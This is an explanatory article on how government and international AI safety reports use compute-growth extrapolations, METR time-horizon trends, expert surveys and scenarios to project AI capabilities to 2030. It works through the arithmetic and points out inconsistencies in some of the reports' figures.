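# How government AI assessments use trend extrapolations, expert surveys and forecasts

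## Which official reports assess advanced AI, and why do they need evidence about the future?

Official assessments of advanced AI are reports that governments and international bodies commission or publish about what the most capable AI systems can do, what harm they might cause and how to reduce it. Most cover general-purpose AI, systems such as ChatGPT that can perform many kinds of task. Officials use these reports to plan laws, budgets and safety measures that will take effect months or years later, when the systems will have changed. The reports therefore have to cover capabilities that nobody has built yet and harms that nobody has observed, so they use growth trends, surveys, forecasts and scenarios as well as experiments.

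### The reports and who stands behind them

The best known of these assessments is the *International AI Safety Report* (the International Report for short). It originated at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The UK government says 30 nations agreed there to build a shared evidence base on the risks of frontier AI, the most advanced systems of the day. The UK then commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher at the Université de Montréal, to chair the work, according to *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a UK government notice on the advisory panel. An interim edition came out in May 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. Two shorter Key Updates appeared between the full editions; the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025) dates the second to 25 November 2025. The February 2026 edition appears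 to be the latest as of December 2026.

The International Report is officially commissioned, but its content is independent. Governments nominate an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts, but the Chair decides on the final wording. Panel members who still disagree can have their views printed. In May 2024, Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish member, objected in print that the tone was too negative and could leave readers thinking the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did. The second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists the secretariat as based at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, and at the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has said it will keep providing a secretariat until the series finds a long-term international home. The UK also commissioned the 2026 edition,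 according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. The United States had a nominee on the panel in January 2025 but is not on the 2026 edition's list of nominating countries.

Three other publications are useful for comparison. The UK AI Security Institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that advises its member states on policy, published *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories through 2030* in February 2026. The UK Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, published a set of AI scenarios in June 2026. The newest report is the *Preliminary Report* of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It was released on 1 July 2026, days before a UN meeting on AI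 governance in Geneva, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio also co-chairs this panel, with Maria Ressa. The *Preliminary Report* has a much wider remit than the International Report, including human rights, culture, education and child safety.

| Report | Date | Commissioning body | Author | How far ahead it looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
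| International Report, interim edition | May 2024 | UK government, after the Bletchley summit | Independent experts under Bengio; 75 contributors | End of 2026 for computing power |
| International Report, first full edition | January 2025 | UK government | Independent experts under Bengio; 96 contributors | End of 2026 and 2030 |
| International Report, two Key Updates | 2025 | UK government | Independent experts under Bengio | Bulletins between editions; the second covers current safeguards |
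| *Frontier AI Trends Report* | December 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | The institute | Mainly trends in its own test results |
| International Report, second full edition | February 2026 | UK government | Independent experts under Bengio; over 100 contributors | 2030, with brief remarks on later years |
| *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories through 2030* | February 2026 | OECD | OECD | 2030 |
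| AI scenarios | June 2026 | UK Government Office for Science | Government Office for Science | Scenarios of possible futures |
| *Preliminary Report* | July 2026 | United Nations | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | "Trajectories" of AI are among its subjects |

Both full editions of the International Report stop at about 2030. The reason given by Bengio (2025) in *International AI Safety Report* was that growth in computing power would more likely than not become infeasible after the 2020s, as data, chips, money and local electricity ran short. A year later, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) added that AI's course becomes even harder to forecast beyond 2030, because researchers might find ways around those shortages.

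### The evidence dilemma

The International Report describes itself as a synthesis of existing research and makes no policy recommendations. It still looks beyond what studies have already shown, because of what it calls the evidence dilemma. Policymakers must either act before the evidence is in and risk adopting useless or harmful measures, or wait for the evidence and risk finding that the harm has already happened.

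The dilemma matters because some risks grow quickly. In January 2025, Bengio gave the example of cheating at school and university with general-purpose AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. No study of its prevalence could have warned teachers in time, because there was almost no cheating to study before it became widespread. The UN panel raised the same problem with member states in 2026, warning that governments that wait for clear evidence may miss their chance to act, Xinhua reported.

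Official reports need evidence about the future because policy takes time to make. If a ministry is considering a rule that will take two years to draft and enforce, whether the rule is sensible depends on what AI systems can do in two years, but the published literature describes systems that are already a year or so old. A report limited to observed results would therefore accurately describe systems that will be out of date when the rule takes effect. A minister who reads only about present capabilities will probably plan as though they will stay the same, which is itself a forecast, and a rather poor one given how much AI has changed in the last few years.

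The January 2025 edition was partly out of date before it was published. It covers evidence up to 5 December 2024. Between then and publication, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored well above any earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. Bengio added a note at the front saying that o3 had made a breakthrough on a reasoning test that many experts, including him, had until recently thought out of reach. He asked readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were written.

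Governments can rely less on prediction. Bengio described early-warning schemes in which a specific safety measure takes effect once new evidence of a risk appears, and others in which a developer must show that a model is safe before releasing it. Under such rules, a government does not need to know when a dangerous capability will arrive. But it still needs some view of the future to decide which capabilities to watch for and whether the safety measure could be ready in time.

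The 2026 edition relies more on forward-looking evidence because Bengio and colleagues narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They argued that the dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is weakest. The edition no longer covers bias, privacy, copyright or environmental effects as separate subjects, although the 2025 edition had listed bias and privacy violations as well-established harms. It still covers cyberattacks and AI-generated fakes, which have solid evidence behind them, but its assessment of risks from future capabilities had to rely on modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical analysis.

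### The kinds of forward-looking evidence

Forward-looking evidence is evidence offered for a claim about what AI will do or cause in the future, rather than what people have already observed. There are several kinds, and a town council could also use most of them to decide how large a school to build.

The council might start with a *trend extrapolation*, which means fitting a curve to past measurements and reading off its future values. If the school has 400 pupils and has been growing by 5% a year, the curve gives about 510 in five years. This is a *conditional projection*: it tells the council what follows if the growth continues, and leaves open how likely that is. In AI, analysts mostly draw such curves through one of three quantities:

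- *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).
- *Algorithmic efficiency* is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. It improves as methods improve.
- A *time horizon* is the length of task that an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step work with little supervision, completes at a stated success rate such as 50% or 80%. The length is the time the task takes a skilled person.

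When one of these grows exponentially, analysts often give its *doubling time*, the time it takes to double.

The council could also ask every head teacher in the region what they expect. That is an *expert survey*, a questionnaire that collects opinions from many specialists, usually once and without anyone scoring the answers later. A *forecasting panel* takes more work. The council would recruit a group, ask each member for the probability that the school will have more than 500 pupils on a given date, perhaps ask again every year, and check the answers when the date arrives. Some panels include *superforecasters*, generalists whom organisers select for an unusually accurate record on past questions. *Forecasting platforms* such as Metaculus collect similar estimates from volunteers online, then combine and score them.

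Finally, the council could write a *scenario* in which the town's largest employer leaves, half the young families leave too, and the new building stands partly empty. The council would use it to test whether its plan would survive those events, without claiming that they will happen or estimating how probable they are. In five years, it can compare the curve and the panel's probabilities with the actual number of pupils, but it can't mark the scenario right or wrong.

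### No written rule for forecasts

The International Report has no rules about which forecasts it can use as evidence, so readers can learn its standards only by looking at which forecasts it includes and how it qualifies them.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short list of principles and procedures, is the closest thing to a rulebook. It requires the writers to consider relevant scientific, technical and socio-economic evidence and evaluate it impartially. Sources must be of high quality but need not be peer reviewed, because the field moves too fast for that, and the writers must acknowledge the sources' limitations where relevant. They must also state where experts agree, and where and why they disagree. The document does not mention forecasts, surveys or scenarios. It covered only the interim and first full editions and called for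 a review before any further report. The UK government's notice records one change up to July 2025, to the list of panel members.

The editions of May 2024 and January 2025 list indicators of high quality, which include making an original contribution, engaging properly with the existing literature, discussing objections in good faith, describing methods and their limitations, and having been influential among scientists. These are sensible tests for a research paper, but they fit a forecast badly. An extrapolation could pass all of them and still be very wrong about 2030, because none of them measures how accurate the forecaster or the method has been in the past.

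The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) comes close to ranking the kinds of evidence in a passage on "loss of control", the possibility that people could no longer constrain advanced AI systems. It noted that little research had assessed this risk and concluded that, in that situation, expert opinion can offer alternative guidance but cannot replace research.

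### From describing disagreement to commissioning forecasts

In the interim edition of May 2024, Bengio and the writing group began the section on future capabilities by acknowledging that "no agreed methodology exists to predict the pace of advancements". They still extended recent growth rates to the end of 2026, when, if the trends held, some models would be trained with 40 to 100 times the compute of the largest models published in 2023. They also used scaling laws, which are regularities researchers have found relating a model's performance on broad measures to its size, data and compute, and considered possible bottlenecks in data, electricity and chips.

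None of this established how capable the systems would be. Scaling laws predict average performance fairly well, but they do not reliably predict when a particular skill will appear. In the edition's example, large language models could add large numbers accurately, when prompted to work step by step, only once they had reached a certain size. The edition also reported that some researchers thought more compute and moderate new ideas could bring AI to a broadly human level, while others thought current methods lacked something basic, such as causal reasoning. The section gave no probability for either view.

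The January 2025 International AI Safety Report used much the same methods as the previous edition but looked further ahead. It extrapolated the compute trend to 2030 and cited new research suggesting that growth on that scale was technically feasible if investment and policy allowed. It also considered inference scaling, in which a trained model uses more computation on each problem, as a second route to progress. Like the previous edition, it concluded that advances could be anything from slow to extremely rapid. That range reflects the uncertainty, but it gives little help to an official who has to choose between two budgets.

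In the foreword to the February 2026 edition, Bengio said that it drew on new work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting studies, "to present more specific scenarios and forecasts". The section on the future now had a date in its title, "Capabilities by 2030". Bengio and colleagues extrapolated the time horizon of AI agents on software tasks as well as the compute trend, quoted experts' dated forecasts for measures such as mathematics scores and electricity use, and set out four OECD scenarios ranging from stalled progress to acceleration.

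The 2026 edition still held that researchers cannot reliably predict when specific capabilities will emerge, and it still found little expert agreement on which path was most likely. Earlier editions had described this disagreement in words. The 2026 edition put numbers on parts of it and turned other parts into scenarios, which officials can use for planning even though the disagreement is no smaller.

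The 2026 disclaimer still describes the report as a synthesis of existing research, but the introduction refers to forecasts "developed with" the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios "developed with" the OECD. Helping to develop evidence goes beyond summarising it. There is a decent case for doing so, since the same edition describes projections outside software engineering as scarce. But the report then partly assesses material that its writers helped to develop, under principles that do not mention forecasts. This is less of a problem for the extrapolation of training compute, which appears in all three editions, because it rests on other researchers' measurements.

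## How do the reports project growth in computing power?

The measurements of training compute come mainly from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models, chips and data centres. The February 2026 edition of the International Report uses them to project AI progress. It says that progress depends on compute, algorithms and data, which have all grown exponentially in recent years, and that models have improved as they grew. If the growth continues, models should be much more capable by 2030.

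The compute used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. Algorithmic efficiency has improved two- to sixfold a year, so a developer who needed 600 chips to train a model last year might need between 100 and 300 to match it this year. Training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year. The fivefold growth in compute already includes this growth in data, because training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) times the amount of training data. Multiplying all three growth rates together would therefore count the growth in data twice.

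The arithmetic is simple, but some of the edition's figures are inconsistent with it. The last step, from more inputs to more capable systems, is also much weaker than the others.

### Two figures for 2030

A quantity that grows at a steady annual rate follows this formula:

growth factor = (annual rate) ^ (number of years)

| Annual rate | After 3 years | After 4 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
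| 2x | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| 3x | 27 | 81 | 243 |
| 4x | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
| 5x | 125 | 625 | 3,125 |
| 6x | 216 | 1,296 | 7,776 |

In the summary box of their section on 2030, Bengio and colleagues cited forecasts that the largest models' training compute could rise 125-fold by 2030, and that there would be enough energy, chips and data to allow this. In the main text, they wrote that the fivefold annual trend would give developers roughly 3,000 times more compute per model by 2030 than today, which is about 24 times the increase in the summary box.

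Five years of fivefold growth gives 3,125, so "today" in the 3,000 figure probably means 2025, the last year in the edition's chart of training compute. The 125-fold figure has no base year or citation. It matches three years of fivefold growth, but counting back from 2030 would make the base year 2027, which was still in the future when the edition came out. It also matches five years of growth at about 2.6-fold a year, much slower than the trend in the main text. A reader can't tell which was meant, and an official who quotes the summary box will give a very different impression from one who quotes the main text.

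Even with an agreed base year, the projection depends heavily on the annual growth rate. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold. Over five years, that range gives total growth of about 1,000-fold to 7,800-fold. The estimated rate also depends on which models are counted and from what year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers the most notable models of all kinds since 2010, reports that training compute grew 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, compute would grow about 1,160-fold in five years, a little over a third of the 3,125-fold growth at the fivefold rate.

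### The efficiency range is wider than the edition suggests

Bengio and colleagues also warned regulators that developers could reach the same capabilities with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030 if algorithmic progress continued at the upper bound of current estimates. They put that upper bound at sixfold a year, which would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 1,300 over the four years from early 2026 to 2030. The range of 10 to 100 fits their lower bound of twofold a year, which gives a factor of 16 over four years, and their central estimate of threefold a year, which gives 81.

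The mistake matters for any rule that uses compute to decide which models it covers. Suppose a law applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If the compute needed to match such a model falls threefold a year, a developer could do it after four years with about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If it falls sixfold a year, about 8 × 10²² FLOP would be enough, and the law would not apply to many of the models it was meant to cover. Bengio and colleagues still rightly conclude that regulators need rules that can adapt to rapid changes in the resources AI development requires.

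Efficiency also adds more uncertainty than compute does. After four years, the high end of the range for compute, which grows four- to sixfold a year, is about five times the low end, while for efficiency, which grows two- to sixfold a year, it is 81 times the low end. Efficiency is harder to measure because researchers can estimate a model's training compute from its chips and training time, but for efficiency they must estimate how much compute an older method would have needed to reach the same result. The edition describes the estimates as highly uncertain because data are limited.

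If both trends continue and the gains multiply, the central estimates imply that developers in 2030 could do what would take about 50,000 times today's compute with today's methods (625 × 81). The low efficiency rate gives a figure of 10,000 times, and the high rate gives 810,000 times.

### What a feasibility study adds

A trend line doesn't show whether the growth can physically continue. In the school example, the town may not have enough houses for all the new families. A feasibility study checks this by counting the houses, but even if there are enough, the families may not come.

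To project growth in computing power, Bengio and colleagues relied on Epoch AI's August 2024 study, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030*. The largest training runs at the time used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch AI took the growth rate to be fourfold a year. Six more years at that rate would give about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Epoch AI then examined four possible limits on this growth. For each, it estimated the supply in 2030, the share one company could get, and the size of the training run that share would allow.

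| Limit | Estimated supply or constraint by 2030 | Largest training run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | Equivalent of 20 to 400 million Nvidia H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (word fragments or their equivalent) | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
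| Delay | Minimum time to process each batch of data | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by scaling up from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,000 H100 chips that needed about 27 megawatts. The new run would use 5,000 times as much computation. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double that gain, and training to last three times as long, which spreads the energy over more days. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama did, or around 6 GW. That is slightly more than the largest single campus in the estimate, so a developer would probably have to spread the training over several sites or run it for most of a year.

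The researchers expected chip production to grow by 30% to 100% a year. Factories could make enough silicon wafers, but the industry was short of high-bandwidth memory and of advanced packaging, which joins processors to that memory.

Text alone would not supply enough data. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens, some 30 times the largest known training set in 2024. Because developers usually increase model size in proportion to data, 30 times the data would support about 900 times the compute, or up to 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is less than half of the target, so the study relied on images, audio and video for the rest. It left out synthetic data, which AI models generate. Data was the most uncertain of the four limits, since nobody knows how much training on video improves a model's reasoning.

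Delay limits the size of training runs because a model has to finish learning from one batch of data before it starts on the next. Larger models take longer to process each batch, and adding chips doesn't remove the wait entirely. This limit would only stop runs at least ten times larger than the one in question.

The researchers concluded that 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030, and that power would probably run short first, followed by chips. They said they set the model's inputs using the evidence they could find plus their "own guesses and intuitions". They did not consider whether anyone would pay for the computing cluster, which they expected to cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch AI's follow-up, *AI in 2030*, again judged that the trends could continue to 2030. It said the most credible reasons for a departure from trend were a change in investor sentiment, tight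 regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research.

Bengio and colleagues cited the 2024 study for the claim that compute per frontier model could keep growing "at current rates" without hitting fundamental bottlenecks in chips or energy. But they put the current rate at fivefold growth a year, and the study tested fourfold growth. Over six years, the fivefold rate yields almost four times as much compute as the fourfold rate.

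Of the two growth figures for 2030, only the smaller gives a training run within the size the study considers feasible. The largest run in Epoch AI's key findings, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Growth of 125-fold would bring that to about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, well below the feasible limit, while 3,000-fold growth would bring it to 1.5 × 10³⁰, more than seven times the limit. The larger run is still within the study's upper estimates for power and chips, so it isn't impossible, but Bengio and colleagues were right to apply the reassurance about supplies to the smaller figure.

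They expected the largest training runs in 2030 to need 4 to 16 GW, and thought that American efforts to build power supplies would probably support runs of about 10 GW. They concluded that energy would probably not prevent scaling, but that follows only for the lower part of their range. For comparison, Epoch AI's later work on the power demands of training put the capacity of all AI data centres in the United States at roughly 5 GW.

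### From more compute to more capable systems

Even if developers get all this compute, someone still has to say what it will buy. The main evidence here is scaling laws. To find one, researchers train a series of models of increasing size, measure each model's error (usually at predicting the next piece of text) and fit a curve. In its simplest form the curve is a power law:

error = a × compute^(−b)

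The constants a and b come from the data. If b were 0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in compute would cut the remaining error by about 11%. Growth of 125-fold would cut the error by 21% and growth of 3,000-fold by 33%, so the two figures for 2030 differ much less in their effect on error than in the amount of compute. Progress by this route is expensive because each further cut of 11% takes ten times as much compute as the last.

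According to Bengio and colleagues, scaling laws have held while model size grew a millionfold, and developers and investors use them to guide very large spending decisions. This is a strong record by the standards of forecasting. Still, Bengio and colleagues called the laws "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees", and warned that they may break down at levels of compute or data beyond current experience. All projections to 2030 involve such levels.

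The interim edition raised a bigger problem, which is that average performance is a poor guide to when a particular skill will appear. Suppose a task has 20 steps and one wrong step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the task about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish 82% of the time. The error per step may have fallen smoothly for years, but the model seems to have learned the task all at once if you only check whether it finishes. If the task is planning a cyberattack, a government most wants to know in advance when models will be able to do it.

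Some sudden gains depend on more than training compute. The jump in models' ability to add large numbers also required people to prompt them in the right way, so an analyst watching only the compute trend could have missed it. Bengio and colleagues reported that researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are and cannot yet tell whether better prediction methods would help. To get closer to what agents can do in practice, Bengio and colleagues used time horizons, which avoid some of this problem by measuring tasks directly.

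GPT-4.5 shows that more compute does not always mean more progress. OpenAI discontinued the model even though its technical improvements were consistent with scaling laws. GPT-5 then outperformed it on a range of tests, including a set of PhD-level science questions, although OpenAI had likely trained GPT-5 with less compute. The scaling laws could not be used to predict whether customers would find the improvement worth the price, or whether OpenAI could get more from the same chips by using them differently.

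Developers now have more ways to raise a model's performance without a larger initial training run. They can let a trained model compute for longer on each problem, or train it further on its own worked solutions where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold. Projections of training compute capture very little of this growth.

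Money could also run out before power or chips do. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the compute for a current frontier training run costs about $500 million, and that the next generation will cost $1 billion to $10 billion. If revenue is lower than expected, companies may cut spending, and the fivefold growth would slow substantially. Improvements would then depend more on better algorithms, the input that researchers measure least well.

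### What the 2026 data show

In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still estimated that the training compute of frontier language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. This does not confirm that the trend continued through 2026, because developers have become secretive. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) noted in a footnote that data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025. A fivefold average since 2020 could hide a slowdown in the last year or so.

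Chip sales are easier to observe, and they have grown more slowly. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI reported in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It had grown about sixfold in 2023, as companies rushed to buy chips after ChatGPT's release. The data showed some signs of a further slowdown, but these were not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

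The 2.5 and the 5 measure growth in different things, so the gap between them does not show that the training trend has halved. The 2.5 describes new chips sold worldwide in a quarter. The 5 describes the compute that one developer uses for one model, on chips it may have held for years. Compute for the largest model can grow faster than chip sales for a while if one developer keeps buying a bigger share of the chips. The total stock of AI computing capacity is a third measure, which Epoch AI estimates has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

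That can't last indefinitely, and it is unclear how much room developers have left. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, their share will double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% in five. After that they can grow only as fast as the total. To keep up fourfold growth, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thought this feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

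Developers have also made training runs larger by making them longer. The time that frontier language models spend in training has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects it to reach about nine months by around 2027, after which longer runs probably aren't worth it, partly because their methods would be out of date before they finished. If training times stopped growing and nothing else changed, fivefold annual growth would fall to about 3.6-fold. Developers could make up the difference with more chips, but the money for those is getting tighter. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

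Data on individual sites give more reason to expect the trend to continue. The 2024 feasibility study estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100 equivalents. According to Epoch AI, the largest known data centre in November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million. Epoch AI also found that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, it would pass 20 million around the start of 2029. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028, which would be well behind that pace, but another company may build a larger site, and a developer can train across several sites.

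Given these figures, growth in training compute is more likely to slow before 2030 than to continue at fivefold a year. The slowdown may not be sharp. If training compute grew fivefold a year from 2025 to 2027 and then threefold a year to 2030, it would still rise 675-fold, to about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That is less than a quarter of what the International Report's 3,000-fold figure implies, and slightly more than the training run that Epoch AI in 2024 judged feasible.

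## How do the reports use measurements of how long a task AI agents can finish?

In the February 2026 edition of the International Report, Bengio and colleagues projected the time horizons of AI agents as well as training compute. They reported that leading agents could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about 30 minutes, with an 80% success rate. They projected that agents would complete tasks lasting several days by 2030 if the trend continued.

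The trend in how long a task AI agents can finish comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit. Its chart is probably the best-known picture of AI progress, and Transformer's critical article *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople endlessly reposting it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has cited METR's trend and tracks its own for cyberattacks.

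### From 170 tasks to a doubling time

METR published its method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues). The study started with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, and the last seven are machine learning research problems of eight hours each. In one nine-minute task, the agent must fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. In one eight-hour task, it must make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster. A computer scores every task.

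The researchers then timed professionals on the tasks. These people had about five years' experience on average and made more than 800 attempts over 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that gives less weight to one very slow person. Failed attempts don't count, and on the longer tasks people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts. For 21 tasks, the researchers estimated the length themselves.

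Next, each AI model attempted each task about eight times. It worked inside a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and keeps it going from step to step. The researchers marked each attempt as a success or a failure and fitted a curve to each model's results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which the model succeeds half the time), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the probability of success to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h × 4^(−1/β).

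OpenAI's o3, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. If β were 0.86, o3 would succeed on 80% of 22-minute tasks, 50% of 110-minute tasks and 20% of nine-hour tasks. That value of β makes the 80% horizon five times shorter than the 50% horizon, in the middle of the range of four to six times that Kwa and colleagues found.

The last step was to plot the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. The horizon of the leading models doubled 11.7 times in about six years, from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3. The line through all 12 leading models gave a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Over five years, the horizon would grow about 195-fold with a doubling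 time of 240 days and about 2,000-fold with one of 166 days.

Kwa and colleagues trusted the slope of the trend more than any single model's horizon, because tasks that happened to be unusually hard for AI would make every model's horizon come out too short without changing the slope. They extended the trend to a horizon of one month, which they counted as 167 working hours, and got a central estimate of mid-2029. Their conclusion gives an 80% range from mid-2028 to mid-2030, although their introduction puts the later end at mid-2031. Both ranges cover only noise in the data. They leave out possible changes in the trend and doubts about how well the tasks represent real work, which Kwa and colleagues said accounted for most of their uncertainty.

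### Several days or a month by 2030

UK-backed publications give two different projections from the seven-month trend. The International Report projects that agents will complete tasks several days long by 2030. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, a summary of expert interviews about what AI still could not do, projected month-long tasks by 2030.

The main difference is the success rate. Bengio and colleagues used 80% and AISI used 50%. To see how much this matters, take the International Report's 30 minutes as the horizon at the start of 2026 and apply this formula:

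months needed = doubling time × log₂(target length / starting length)

An eight-hour task is 16 times as long as a 30-minute one, so it is four doublings away. A 40-hour task is 80 times as long, or about 6.3 doublings away.

| Task length at 80% success | Doublings from 30 minutes | Date if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Date if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours (a working day) | 4 | May 2028 | May 2027 |
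| 40 hours (a working week) | 6.3 | September 2029 | February 2028 |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 8.4 | November 2030 | October 2028 |

If the same agents have a 50% horizon of two and a half hours, five times as long as their 80% horizon, a working month is only 6.1 doublings away, and the seven-month trend reaches that length in July 2029. Using the 50% horizon instead of the 80% horizon makes every date in the seven-month column about 16 months earlier for the same agents.

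"By 2030" is also vague, because it could mean the start or the end of that year. If the 80% horizon doubles every seven months, it would be about 58 hours at the start of 2030, which fits the International Report's "several days". By the end of the year it would be about 190 hours, which is more than a working month.

The doubling time matters even more than the success rate because its effect grows with each doubling. If the horizon doubles every four months, the 80% horizon at the start of 2030 would be about 2,050 hours, roughly a working year. An official would plan very differently for agents that can do a year's work unaided than for agents that can do a week's. METR's recent estimates of the doubling time are much closer to four months than to seven.

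### The gap between test tasks and ordinary work

Bengio and colleagues attached three caveats to their projection. An 80% success rate is too low for much professional work, the test tasks are less messy than real ones, and nearly all of them involve software.

Reliability matters because if an agent fails at one task in five, a company needs people to check all of its work, which takes time too. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its results, explains why METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, which would have to be very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. If o3's curve kept the shape in the example above, its 99% horizon would be about half a minute. This isn't a measurement, but it illustrates how much shorter tasks have to be for an agent to finish them reliably.

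Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as whether the surroundings change mid-task or resources are limited. Models did worse on messier tasks, even after allowing for length. But they improved at a similar rate on more and less messy tasks, and progress on the messier ones had not levelled off. This supports the trend's rate of improvement, though even the messier tasks were scored automatically, which real work rarely is. METR later found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when it was scored automatically.

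The people METR timed also lacked the knowledge of the project that most employees have. On a small set of METR's own software issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the agents performed as the contractors' times would predict. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a task that METR counts as eight hours would take an experienced employee roughly half an hour to an hour and a half. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer.

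METR (2026) reported in January that time horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but that horizons for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. If horizons double every seven months, these tasks are three to four years behind software. METR also found exponential growth in other kinds of work, so the software trend may be a fair guide to how fast horizons grow elsewhere, if not to when they will reach a given length.

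In some fields, however, a time horizon means very little. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) cites earlier studies, one of video understanding and one of a broad range of economically relevant tasks, in which the time a task takes people poorly predicted whether AI could do it. If an agent fails at many ten-minute tasks and succeeds at many ten-hour ones, no single task length describes what it can do.

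### Errors in the horizons and errors in the trend

Much of the technical criticism concerns the horizons of individual models. Errors in these horizons affect a projection less than an error in the doubling time, whose effect grows with the length of the projection. If every horizon is too long by a factor of two, the projected dates become later by one doubling time, or seven months at the original pace. A factor of ten makes them about 23 months later.

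The estimates of how long people take on each task are one source of error. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis without treating those estimates as exact. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The analysis could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would bias the trend.

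In its January note, METR said the error bars on its task-length estimates have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and are wider for the newest models. It also saw little point in caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

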